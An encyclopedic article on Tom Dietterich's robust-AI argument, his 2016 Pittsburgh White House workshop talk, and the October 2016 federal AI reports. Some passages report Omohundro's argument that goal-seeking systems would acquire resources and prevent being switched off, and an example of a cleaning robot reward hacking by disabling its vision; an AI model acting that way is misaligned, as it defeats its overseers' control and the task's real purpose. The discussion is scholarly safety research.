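# Tom Dietterich at the 2016 White House workshop on safety and control for AI

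## Dietterich's case for robust AI before June 2016

Thomas G. Dietterich is a computer scientist at Oregon State University who has spent his career on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs derive their rules from data. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1984, joined Oregon State the next year, edited the journal *Machine Learning* for most of the 1990s and helped found the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2000. From 2014 to 2016 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. On 28 June 2016 he spoke in Pittsburgh at a public workshop on AI safety and control, one of a series that the White House co-hosted that year. By then he had argued for some time that the most realistic danger from AI was that it would fail at important tasks, and that researchers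 should make systems robust enough to stay safe and useful when their models, inputs or users are wrong.

### The White House workshops

The White House co-host was the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced that OSTP would hold four public workshops on AI and that a new subcommittee would bring federal agencies together on the subject. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, took the announcement as a sign that the topic had become prominent.

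Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) gives Felten's reasons in full. After years of slow progress, a series of breakthroughs had drawn money and attention to the field. AI still handled only narrow tasks, but its use was spreading in medicine, education and transport. It would create some jobs and remove others. On safety, Felten said that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" and that people were relying on them more and more to advise on decisions and run machinery. The subcommittee would follow technical milestones and coordinate the agencies, and the workshops would contribute to a public report later in the year.

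The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report Felten had promised, lists the five workshops OSTP held: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, emerging topics in Palo Alto on 23 June (the late addition), safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended in person. OSTP also asked for written public comments, and Felten and Lyons (2016) counted 161 responses.

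Before the Pittsburgh workshop, Dietterich described two of his ecological projects, one on African weather and one on bird migration, at the Washington workshop in the same series, which AAAI co-hosted. He also discussed biased data in an email to Conn (2016), who covered the first two workshops in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*. Volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect birds and police patrol where they expect criminals, so both groups collect skewed records. Algorithms can model and correct for such a bias if the data vary enough, but he wrote that "nothing can be done" where the bias is extreme.

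### The presidential address

Dietterich made his fullest case for robust AI in his presidential address to the AAAI conference in Phoenix on 14 February 2016. *AI Magazine* printed the address in autumn 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich 2017). The printed version is a good guide to his argument but a poor one to his exact words, because it includes some later material, such as a poker program's victory in 2017.

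Dietterich began with the field's successes. Google's speech recogniser got 23% of words wrong in 2013 and 8% in 2015. In a standard image-labelling test, the share of pictures for which all five of a program's best guesses were wrong fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. These figures measure performance on test cases much like the training cases, and funding went to that kind of progress. Dietterich had told the charity evaluator GiveWell that funding agencies tended to care less about safety research than about basic capabilities (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014).

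These successes were now tempting companies and governments to use AI where mistakes can kill people or wreck infrastructure. Dietterich named self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons. Trading programs act too fast for anyone to check each trade. A flaw in one battlefield robot could be present in every robot in the force. For weapons, he called for more than research. He said nobody should deploy them without strong guarantees for the combined system of robot and human, and he thought a treaty banning them would be safer. Two years earlier, he had told GiveWell that violations of such a ban could be hard to detect.

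Dietterich said that high-stakes systems must withstand mistakes by their operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and things their models omit. He concentrated on the last two. Known unknowns are uncertainties that a system's model represents, so the system can reason about them explicitly, as when a diagnostic program gives each disease on its list a probability. Unknown unknowns are features of the world that the model leaves out, such as a disease that no one has listed.

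Dietterich gave two reasons why every AI system will have to act on a model of the world that is incomplete and partly wrong. First, no one can list all the conditions an action depends on, or all its consequences. For a car to start, for example, it needs fuel and a charged battery, but there must also be no potato in the tailpipe. Second, according to learning theory, a learned model's error rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

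He then went through eight ideas already circulating among researchers. The first four deal with known unknowns, and all modify ordinary optimisation, the search for the plan that scores best on some objective. Ordinary optimisation assumes the objective and constraints are correct. The best-scoring plan also tends to sit at the edge of what the constraints allow, where Dietterich thought the model was most likely to be wrong.

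Idea 1, robust optimisation, brings in an imaginary adversary. The planner picks a plan x to make the score J as high as possible, and the adversary then picks errors δ in the model's parameters to make it as low as possible:

max over x, min over δ, of J(x; δ), with the total size of the errors at most B.

Without the budget B, the adversary can build a case so bad that only very poor plans survive it. By solving the problem for several values of B, a designer can see how much performance the plan gives up for each extra degree of protection.

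Idea 2 is regularisation, a penalty on complicated models that nearly all machine-learning practitioners use to stop a program from memorising its training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had shown in 2009 that for linear support vector machines, a type of classifier, the penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who can shift the training examples by a limited amount, set by the strength of the penalty.

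Idea 3 changes the planner's objective from the average outcome to one that gives weight to bad outcomes (see the worked example below). Idea 4, robust inference, treats the model's probabilities as uncertain, either by placing a probability distribution over them or by reasoning with sets of distributions. For example, a medical diagnosis program can choose the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that later tests would not overturn.

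### A worked example: judging a policy by its worst cases

A planner normally selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected reward. Dietterich gave the example of managing an endangered species, where a policy's expected reward might look good even though the species dies out a quarter of the time. He considered conditional value at risk (CVaR) one of the best alternatives. The designer chooses a fraction α, and the planner maximises the average reward over the worst α of outcomes.

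In an invented example, policy A earns 100 in 99% of cases and loses 1,000 in the other 1%, while policy B always earns 80. A's mean is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so a planner that maximizes the mean picks A. With α at 5%, CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. For A, these are the 1% that lose 1,000 and another 4% that earn 100, so its CVaR is (0.01 × −1,000 + 0.04 × 100) ÷ 0.05 = −120. B's CVaR is 80, so a planner that maximizes CVaR picks B.

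Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proved in 2015 that the best policy under CVaR is also the one that does best on average against an adversary who can multiply the model's probabilities. The product of the multipliers along any course of events can be at most 1/α, which is 20 in this case. The adversary could therefore raise the chance of A's loss from 1% to 20%, which would make A's mean 0.2 × −1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = −120, the same as its CVaR. Planning with CVaR thus gives some protection against wrong probabilities as well as bad luck.

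The protection has a limit, because the adversary can do nothing except multiply. Suppose the true chance of the loss is 1% and the model has it wrong:

| Chance of the loss in the model | Mean of A | Average of A's worst 5% | Choice under CVaR (B earns 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89 | −120 | B |
| 0.01% | 99.89 | 97.8 | A |
| 0 (loss left out) | 100 | 100 | A |

A planner using CVaR switches to the safe policy once the loss has a modeled probability of about 0.09%, whereas one using the mean switches only at about 1.8%. This margin is useful for known unknowns, where the designers thought of the loss but underestimated its probability. It does not help with unknown unknowns, because a loss the designers never thought of has a modeled probability of zero. CVaR's twentyfold weighting leaves that at zero, and the planner picks A with no sign of trouble.

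### Unknown unknowns and the search for anomalies

Ideas 5 to 8 address what a model omits. Idea 5 is to detect that the model has failed before the system acts on it, and Dietterich drew on a failure in his own group's work. Ecologists judge the health of streams by the insects living in them, and the group had trained a vision system to tell 54 kinds apart. It did well in tests, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures. The usual training method assigns every possible image to one of the 54 kinds, so the system labels every twig as an insect. The group tried having the system abstain when its confidence was low. At the best balance they reported, it still rejected about 20% of the known insects as new and accepted about 20% of the new objects as known insects, rates Dietterich called unacceptably high.

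Their next attempt used anomaly detection, methods that flag inputs unlike those a system was trained on. A separate program scores how unusual each input is, and only inputs that score below a threshold go to the classifier. The group tested this on images of letters, with A and B as the known classes and the rest of the alphabet as anomalies. It worked better than a method based on the classifier's own confidence, but to miss fewer than 5% of the anomalies, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

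Idea 6 is to use causal models, which represent causes and effects. They carry over to new settings better than models of correlation alone, provided the same causes are at work. Idea 7 is to keep a portfolio of methods in case one fails. Dietterich's example was SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for a class of logic problems. It solved 92% of a benchmark set within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver. The comparison makes the idea look a little stronger than it is, since a logic solver can detect when it has found a solution and a group of learned classifiers cannot. He also wanted systems to represent the same thing in several ways, such as by its appearance and its use. Idea 8 is to expand the model, as the builders of large knowledge bases do, but any added fact may be wrong and cause errors in later inferences.

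The half of the catalogue on known unknowns is much more mature than the half on unknown unknowns. Dietterich could cite theorems for the first, while for the second he had promising prototypes and some discouraging error rates. He said he hoped others would extend the list.

Dietterich's own research was on this weaker side. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had run a grants competition after Elon Musk gave it $10 million. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that he received $200,000 for a project on anomaly detection and explanation. The proposal contrasted closed worlds, which contain only what the designers specified, with open worlds, where a system meets objects and events they did not foresee. In an open world, the planned algorithms would first rule out actions with unsafe outcomes, then choose the most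 rewarding of the rest, and would ask people for help when unsure.

An early result from the project supported his diagnosis. The team tested a standard classifier on examples from categories absent from its training data. The more data from familiar categories it had been trained on, the more confidently it assigned the new examples to those categories.

Kumar also noted that in spring 2016 Dietterich spoke on testing and verification at the Hastings Center in New York State, gave his talk "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence" again in Shenzhen and Nanjing, and took part in a colloquium of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

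### What he said about larger risks

Dietterich was asked about catastrophic risk in the 2014 interview, well before the White House took an interest. GiveWell recorded that he did not rule out a chain reaction of self-improving machines but saw no evidence that one was likely. One of his reasons, now dated, was that most learning systems of the time soon ran out of memory. CALO, a military-funded assistant he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. In the short term he was more worried about crime, especially malware that mutates and bots that spread rumours to move share prices. He also described systems that act alone but consult a person on difficult decisions. He said the hard part was getting the machine to recognise which decisions are difficult, which is close to the problem he later called unknown unknowns.

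In January 2015, with several famous people warning that AI might end humanity, he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former AAAI president, responded in a public statement, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That October they published a revised version in a computing magazine, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), *Rise of Concerns About AI*. It names five near-term risks:

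- bugs, including bad behaviour in situations nobody foresaw;
- cyberattacks, among them attacks that tamper with training data;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that carries out a badly worded order literally, like a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible;
- shared control, where a person must take over from the machine without a clear picture of what is going on, as has happened in airline accidents;
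- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

Much of this returned in the 2016 address. The tone on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, shifted between the two versions. The early version described doomsday scenarios as "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Dietterich took the same position in a March 2015 interview for his university's press office, telling Stauth (2015) that "the biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". Stauth's article was titled *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*. The October article omits the science-fiction sentence. Instead, Dietterich and Horvitz urged computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future", and called for deeper study of superintelligence.

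Both men doubted an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Dietterich explained his doubts most carefully in a 2015 essay for the website Edge, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that an explosion would require a system to repeat a cycle of four steps. It must run experiments on the world, since reasoning alone seldom extends knowledge. It must keep discovering structure that makes hard problems tractable, because the computation needed to solve most interesting problems was then thought to grow exponentially with their size. It must design new hardware and algorithms that exploit those discoveries. And it must give its creations autonomy and resources so that they can repeat the process.

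He considered only the last step dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. But he said that with enough attempts, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion." He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on. He answered the worry that a devious machine might talk people into giving it more by saying that engineers restrict the resources of new devices every day. Later that year he told Communications of the ACM that he saw no reason to expect a threshold at which intelligence suddenly takes off.

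Critics attacked several parts of the argument. Its appeal to computational complexity is probably the weakest. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, on Gwern.net, answers other writers who made the same appeal. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not efficient solutions to every hard problem. Dietterich had allowed that the understanding of complexity might be wrong.

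Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, warned against confidently dismissing AI risk. In a passage that Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reproduces, he recalled that Leo Szilárd thought of the chain reaction less than a day after Ernest Rutherford asserted that nobody would ever extract atomic energy. The example counts against people who thought AI could pose no risk for centuries, but Dietterich was not one of them.

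A post on the forum LessWrong challenged the January statement more directly. Its author later changed the title to *(misleading title removed)*. Dietterich and Horvitz had treated runaway superintelligence as another case of a badly worded instruction, which systems could handle by monitoring themselves and asking for guidance. The post objected that they never engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a qualitatively harder problem, and that existing systems were notoriously bad at noticing their own confusion. Commenters called this reading unfair, and one pointed out that Dietterich was the second signatory listed on the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI safety.

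They had a point about his attitude, but the objection to his argument stands. His answer to the devious machine relied on the devices engineers were testing in 2015, which did not act to evade their limits. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* records that, in the same Edge collection, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goal-seeking systems would do better at their goals by acquiring money and computing power and by preventing anyone from switching them off. If Omohundro was right, such a system would work to remove the limit on resources that Dietterich proposed at the fourth step.

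## The Pittsburgh workshop and what Dietterich said there

The Pittsburgh event took two days, and only the second was part of the White House series. On Monday 27 June 2016, Carnegie Mellon University held a technical meeting. On Tuesday 28 June, the university and OSTP held the public workshop at which Dietterich spoke. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the plan for the Monday meeting. The university planned to invite white papers from researchers, discuss how AI specialists might work with assurance specialists (people who produce the evidence that a system is safe), and bring the results to the public workshop.

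### The programme and its purpose

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists nine speakers for the Monday. Felten of OSTP, the organiser William Scherlis and Dietterich's co-author Horvitz opened the meeting. Andrew Moore and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute followed, and then Dario Amodei of Google Brain, Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon and Robert Rahmer of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. On the Tuesday, after a welcome from Felten and Scherlis, 17 people spoke in four sessions:

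| Session on 28 June | Speakers |
|---|---|
| AI applications, safety requirements, big ideas | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), John Launchbury (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency), Jason Matheny (IARPA), Andy Grotto (National Security Council) |
| AI algorithms, intrinsic safety, explanations, evaluations | Claire Tomlin (Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Emma Brunskill (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Littman (Brown) |
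| Mathematical models and reasoning | Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon), Kathleen Fisher (Tufts), Sarah Loos (Google), Jeannette Wing (Microsoft) |
| Systems and safety engineering | Mike Wagner (Carnegie Mellon), Drew Bagnell (Uber), Reid Simmons (National Science Foundation), Brian Murray (ZF, a maker of car parts), Doug Schmidt (Vanderbilt) |

The title of Dietterich's session did not at first include the words "intrinsic safety". They are missing from an invitation on CPS-VO, a website for researchers, and from *Littman Is An Invited Speaker For The White House's Workshop* (Polhemus, 2016), a notice from Brown University. The added words presumably meant safety that comes from the algorithm itself, since the last session of the day dealt with the engineering around it.

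Scherlis set out his aims in a press release, Spice (2016), *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*. He thought there was "a window of opportunity" because companies were only starting to build AI into products, so safety and control could still become part of normal engineering practice. He wanted to do this without giving up much function or learning ability, and he hoped it would also make engineers more productive. The release discussed how a system could stay safe while dealing with people, continuing to learn, and meeting other systems that were also learning. Its example was a car driving through roadworks on a rainy night and trying to get its driver's attention to hand over control.

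### The mood in the room

One attendee, who came because he or she was interested in whether people could keep control of very capable AI, published notes covering both days. At any given time, 70 to 100 people were watching. Most talks were about checking and improving the reliability of current systems, with cars and health care as the usual examples. Speakers worried about both accidents themselves and the public reaction to them. Moore warned that a single accident could make people overlook hundreds of lives saved, and that AI research might then freeze. Grotto compared AI with genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely rejected despite what he saw as their benefits.

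Few people took loss of control seriously. Felten did not expect a robot apocalypse, and most people there seemed to agree. Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room, to some amusement, and said that scientists would have to engage with the experts who worried about it. He did not say whether he shared the worry. Mallah, who gave the subject its fullest treatment, argued that even a slight mismatch between a machine's values and people's could end very badly. Nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed. Le Goues wanted to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. When a panel discussed what governments should do, no one would say that they should regulate AI designs. The panellists preferred guidance and certification standards.

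The attendee admitted that the notes favor points relevant to the control of advanced AI and skip much of the ordinary engineering, so superintelligence seems to have come up more often than it did. That bias should not have exaggerated the indifference, and if anything it hid some of it. The evidence for indifference is weaker because the attendee never asked people directly what they knew of the arguments, and later conceded that some who found them reasonable may have kept quiet.

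Other evidence agrees with the notes. In *Transcript*, a podcast interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) described watching all four of the planned White House events and hearing researchers repeatedly insist on discussing only short-term issues. The same researchers would then describe work on control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought mattered for advanced AI too. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts a response to OSTP's request for comments in which AAAI expressed similar views. The society said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also called research on safer and more robust methods urgent and proposed a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

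### What survives of the talk

The available account of Dietterich's own talk is one paragraph in the attendee's notes. Somebody evidently filmed the workshop, since Carnegie Mellon headed its programme "Recorded Sessions" and MIRI was linking to videos in October 2016. But web searches turn up no transcript or recording of his talk, and no copy of the workshop report that, according to Spice, the university was going to issue "late this summer".

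Slides would be the next best source for what Dietterich said. Horvitz's *AI, Responsibility, and Society* lists a presentation on safety and robustness for Carnegie Mellon and OSTP. SoS-VO (2017), a set of slides from the following February, reuses material by Wagner and Moore but has nothing from Dietterich. Dietterich's own list, *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich*, links to slides for his Washington talk of 7 June and for a keynote on anomaly detection on 24 June, but has no entry for Pittsburgh. The list is a selection, so the omission is little evidence of how he regarded the talk.

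The attendee's notes can be checked against a machine transcript of one other speaker's talk, Amodei's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This is apparently the talk he gave on the Monday, because he refers to earlier remarks by "Bill" and "Eric". According to the notes, Amodei called fears about superintelligence extreme versions of accident risk, thought it too early to work on them directly, and recommended that researchers start with the safety of current systems. All three points are in the transcript, the first almost word for word. The attendee gets the name of Amodei's employer slightly wrong and leaves out nearly all his technical proposals, such as having a learning program ask for human judgement only occasionally. If the notes on Dietterich are similar, they are a fair guide to his main points, but the absence of a point from them is weak evidence that he didn't make it.

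### Dietterich's argument in Pittsburgh

Dietterich began by saying that AI researchers had not paid enough attention to safety, reliability and robustness, and that this had to change. He then distinguished errors within the scope of a model from phenomena that the model leaves out. He had built his presidential address around this distinction between known and unknown unknowns. Horvitz had made much the same distinction the day before, and had suggested stacking several models and investigating any problem that showed up in one of them.

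The notes record remedies only for what a model leaves out:

- widen the model, so that it leaves out less;
- run several models in parallel, so that one may catch what another misses;
- search creatively for flaws.

Wider models and parallel models both come from the list of eight ideas in the address. The search for flaws is not on that list, at least in the printed version. Dietterich had described a similar method a month earlier in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (Dietterich 2016), his slides for another meeting. An engineer defines the bad outcomes, such as a collision, and then uses AI search methods to find the most likely paths to them. Dietterich called this adversarial testing. It is unknown whether he described it the same way in Pittsburgh, but the notes record the concession that such a search can find many problems but cannot verify that a system is safe.

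The attendee's notes don't include anomaly detection or causal models. It would be odd if Dietterich had left out anomaly detection, since he researched it and had given a keynote on it four days earlier. The attendee may well have omitted it as one of the more mundane parts.

### Knowledge-level redundancy

The most distinctive idea in the notes is knowledge-level redundancy, which means identifying a thing by several independent descriptions. Dietterich's example was a system that identifies an object both by who owns it (an "ownership facet") and by what it is for (a "goal facet"). Combining the two makes the system less likely to overlook something important about the object. The attendee later explained that the system checks that an object fits all its descriptions before treating the identification as certain.

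The printed address gives a fuller account under the name "knowledge-level portfolios". Dietterich borrows an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. A child's toy arch has a structure, two upright blocks with a third across the top. It also affects how you play with it, because you have to change hands to push a toy car through. A program given both descriptions could recognise an unusually shaped arch by checking whether a hand could follow the car.

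Dietterich argued that current programs mostly understand things in only one way. He showed a picture that an image-captioning program had correctly described as a black and white cat sitting on a chair. The program had learned which words people use for which kinds of image, and it produced "sitting" because that word often appears in captions with cats and chairs. It had no knowledge that the cat had an owner, that the owner might want the chair, or that the cat leaves hair on it, so it could not predict that the cat would soon be somewhere else.

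Dietterich's group had used monochrome images for its insect classifier because tests showed that colour was not needed to tell the known insects apart. The group later found that colour was very useful for spotting insects of a new kind, as he reported in *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Designers who keep only what the main task requires may therefore throw away the evidence that something is unfamiliar.

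Dietterich told the workshop that this sort of redundancy would require wider experience and more data. In the address, he had in mind computers that perform tasks, pursue goals through conversation and deal with other agents, which is much harder to arrange than a larger collection of labelled photographs. He also noted there that a program with several independent views of an object can learn to recognise it from less data. The two remarks are compatible because a program may need fewer examples of each thing but still needs more kinds of experience.

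### How much parallel models help

Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose a detector misses 2% of dangerous inputs. The designer adds more detectors of the same quality, and the system stops if any of them raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, two detectors both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of dangerous inputs. But if half of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the photographs used to train them all, every detector misses the same 1% of dangerous inputs, however many detectors there are.

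| Detectors | Missed per million dangerous inputs, errors independent | Missed per million, half of each detector's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 | about 10,100 |
| 3 | 8 | about 10,000 |

When the detectors' misses share a cause, the second detector removes only about half of them and the third removes hardly any. A designer who assumed the misses were independent would estimate the pair's failure rate at a twenty-fifth of its true value.

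The best argument for redundancy at the level of knowledge is that programs using different kinds of knowledge are less likely to make the same mistake. Two vision programs trained on the same pictures are likely to be fooled by the same picture. A program that analyzes an object's shape and another that reasons about its purpose have fewer weaknesses in common, though both may still fail if they share a camera or if their designer overlooked the same thing in each.

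Extra detectors also cause more false alarms. If each one wrongly stops 5% of harmless inputs, two independent detectors stop 9.75% and three stop about 14%. Every new component can also be faulty. The attendee remembered one participant saying that in cybersecurity, a third of exploits take advantage of the security systems themselves.

### How much testing can prove

Searching for flaws makes sense partly because ordinary testing is slow at ruling out rare failures. Suppose a system must fail less than once in a million uses. If it failed exactly that often, the chance that it would get through n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. At an hour per trial,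 3 million trials take 342 years, so a developer would have to run many at once or use a simulator.

Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those tested. Three million clean runs in dry weather are almost no evidence of how a system will handle roadworks on a rainy night. Testers can add rain to the tests, but they can't add unknown unknowns, the conditions they haven't thought of.

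A directed search can be better than random trials at finding a rare flaw. Suppose a certain combination of events makes the system fail once in 10 million uses. Three million random trials have only a 26% chance of including that combination, so the system will probably pass. That result would be correct, because the failure rate is below one in a million, but the system will still fail about 100 times in a billion uses. A search that works backwards from the failure may find the combination much sooner.

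A search for failures cannot quantify the risk that remains, because the formula for random trials assumes that they resemble ordinary use, and a search deliberately picks cases that do not. If a search finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the search may not have tried the right cases, so Dietterich was right not to call it verification.

### People working with AI systems

The attendee recorded nothing Dietterich said in his talk about how people and AI systems should work together, although the rainy-night handover in the press release was a problem of this kind. His views at the time are in the transparency slides, dated 27 May 2016. He prepared the slides for a different workshop, listed in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* for 28 and 29 May, and there is no evidence that he repeated those views in Pittsburgh.

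Dietterich wrote that to work successfully with an AI system, a person needs to understand what it knows and does not know, what it can and cannot do, and when to trust it. The person also needs to be able to predict its behaviour, including when it will stop to ask a question. He gave a discouraging precedent for relying on the system's explanations to provide this understanding. In the 1980s, companies that sold expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) found that customers demanded an explanation facility, but in practice no one used it.

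He thought people were too ready to trust a system after a little experience with it. Perhaps they assume that its answers rest on broad principles when they rest on thousands of memorised cases. If so, a good record on familiar cases could lead a user to rely on the system in the situations where it is weakest. A biologist would have come to trust the stream-insect classifier after seeing it identify insects correctly, but it would also have labelled every twig as an insect.

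Some of what a system has learned may have no short explanation, just as some theorems have no short proof. An explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer. One test he suggested was to let the user edit the explanation, for example by deleting a feature that should not matter, and see whether the classifier's behaviour changed accordingly.

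Testing a system in complicated situations is also difficult because a staged test may contain "tells", accidental clues that give away the answer. Dietterich mentioned the "tank in the trees" problem, named after an old and possibly apocryphal story about a program that seemed to recognise hidden tanks but had learned to recognise the weather on the day of the photographs. A baggage scanner tested with simulated weapons might likewise learn to spot the simulation.

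He also asked how to tell whether an explanation is good. He put two question marks beside user satisfaction and suggested more demanding measures: whether users act appropriately on the explanation, whether they learn when not to trust the system, and whether they can predict when it will ask for help. Studies with human users could measure these, but they are expensive, and he left open whether a cheaper method could replace them.

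## What the federal reports of October 2016 took up

The government published two reports on AI in October 2016, about fifteen weeks after the Pittsburgh workshop. Both discussed systems that stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions, better testing, and people and machines working as a team, all of which Dietterich had been advocating. One cites an article of his. Most of the overlap could be explained by something other than his influence.

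### How the two reports were written

The policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from a National Science and Technology Council subcommittee that Felten had announced in May and now co-chaired. The subcommittee drew on the five workshops. Government staff also attended the separate meetings that the hosts held alongside them, such as Carnegie Mellon's on the Monday.

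OSTP (2016) invited written comments until 22 July. Felten and Lyons reported that the 161 replies came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. According to the policy report, commenters generally opposed broad regulation of AI research and wanted agencies to adapt their existing rules. The panellists in Pittsburgh had expressed much the same view.

The R&D plan is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). On 15 June 2016 Felten's subcommittee asked the body that coordinates federal computing research to prepare it, and a task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA wrote it. The task force also used the public comments, along with discussions at public meetings and data from the agencies. It looked for research that companies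 were unlikely to pay for and grouped it under seven strategies. Each agency could still choose its own projects.

### Reliability in an open world

The council wrote that moving a system safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" outside is a major challenge. This challenge is close to Dietterich's problem of unknown unknowns. The policy report describes adapting to unforeseen situations as difficult but necessary for safety, and offers no method for it.

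For examples the council turned to a paper by Amodei and five colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which several workshop speakers had mentioned. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, had announced the paper six days before the public workshop as an attempt to ground a speculative debate in real machine-learning research. The policy report quotes its five problems, each with a cleaning robot as the example:

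- side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean;
- reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision;
- scalable oversight: it must decide what to throw away when it can only occasionally ask people what they want to keep;
- safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
- distributional shift: it cleans an office by rules that were safe only on a factory floor.

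Only the last is close to Dietterich's main concern. The council described the overall problem as giving machines common sense and said researchers were making slow progress.

The chapter on vehicles better shows how demanding the open world is. American roads had about one death per 100 million vehicle miles. By the arithmetic for rare failures given earlier, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse. X, Google's sister company for experimental projects, said in a comment OSTP published that its cars had driven themselves 1.7 million miles in seven years. At that rate, 300 million miles would take more than 1,200 years.

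The council suggested that carmakers share data on accidents and near misses, as airlines do. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so they reveal faults sooner. Sharing also lets every company prepare for surprises that only one has encountered, though it doesn't help with those that are new to all of them.

The council's longer-term answer was to make AI more like an established branch of engineering. Such fields tend to begin as a craft that relies on intuition, then develop rules of thumb and organised production, and finally acquire rigorous methods and settled theory. The council thought that parts of machine learning were still as much art as science, and that the makers of aircraft, bridges and power plants could teach AI specialists how to check a system and argue that it is safe. In Recommendation 19, which assigns no task to any federal agency, the council asked AI professionals,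 safety professionals and their societies to work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

The R&D plan treats safety as a subject for federal research. Strategy 4 names four sources of risk:

- complex environments, which have too many possible states to test and may include conditions nobody considered during design;
- emergent behaviour, when a system goes on learning after its release and becomes hard to predict;
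- badly specified goals, which differ from what the programmer meant;
- human-machine interaction, because the system's safety may depend on how people respond to it.

The task force wanted more research on explanation, trust, attacks, and verification and validation. It defined verification as showing that a system meets its formal specification, and validation as showing that it meets its users' needs. A system can meet its specification and still fail in situations the specification doesn't cover. The task force accepted that designers may not have thought of every condition for systems that run alone for long periods. It suggested that such systems might need to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults.

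Its example was anomaly detection, the subject of Dietterich's own research. In 2003, NASA built a monitoring program that learned from data, because hand-made models were not good enough at spotting anomalies. NASA used the program on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing a version on a military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The program succeeded in an easier setting than Dietterich's streams, since a valve has far fewer normal states than a river has insects and twigs.

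### Testing for bad outcomes

The policy report relies on Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, for its discussion of testing. Moore argued that extensive testing was the best protection available because AI algorithms are so opaque. He said developers should write a long list of possible bad outcomes and create many specialised tests to rule them out.

The council illustrated the need with a program that captioned photographs. It had labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although tests had shown it to be accurate on a high percentage of photos. The program had no concept of race and no knowledge of the history that made this mistake so much worse than others.

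A good average can hide such a fault. Suppose a test set has 100,000 photos, of which 100 are close-ups of dark-skinned faces, and the program gives 10 of those an offensive caption. The 10 errors lower its overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But on a test using only such close-ups, the program would fail 10% of the time, and thirty photos would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one offensive caption (1 − 0.9³⁰).

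Moore's method resembles the adversarial testing in Dietterich's May 2016 slides, though Moore proposed a set of tests for each outcome, while Dietterich wanted an automated search. Both methods start from a bad outcome, so the tester doesn't need to know in advance what will cause it. This helps because there are usually far fewer kinds of disaster than ways of reaching them.

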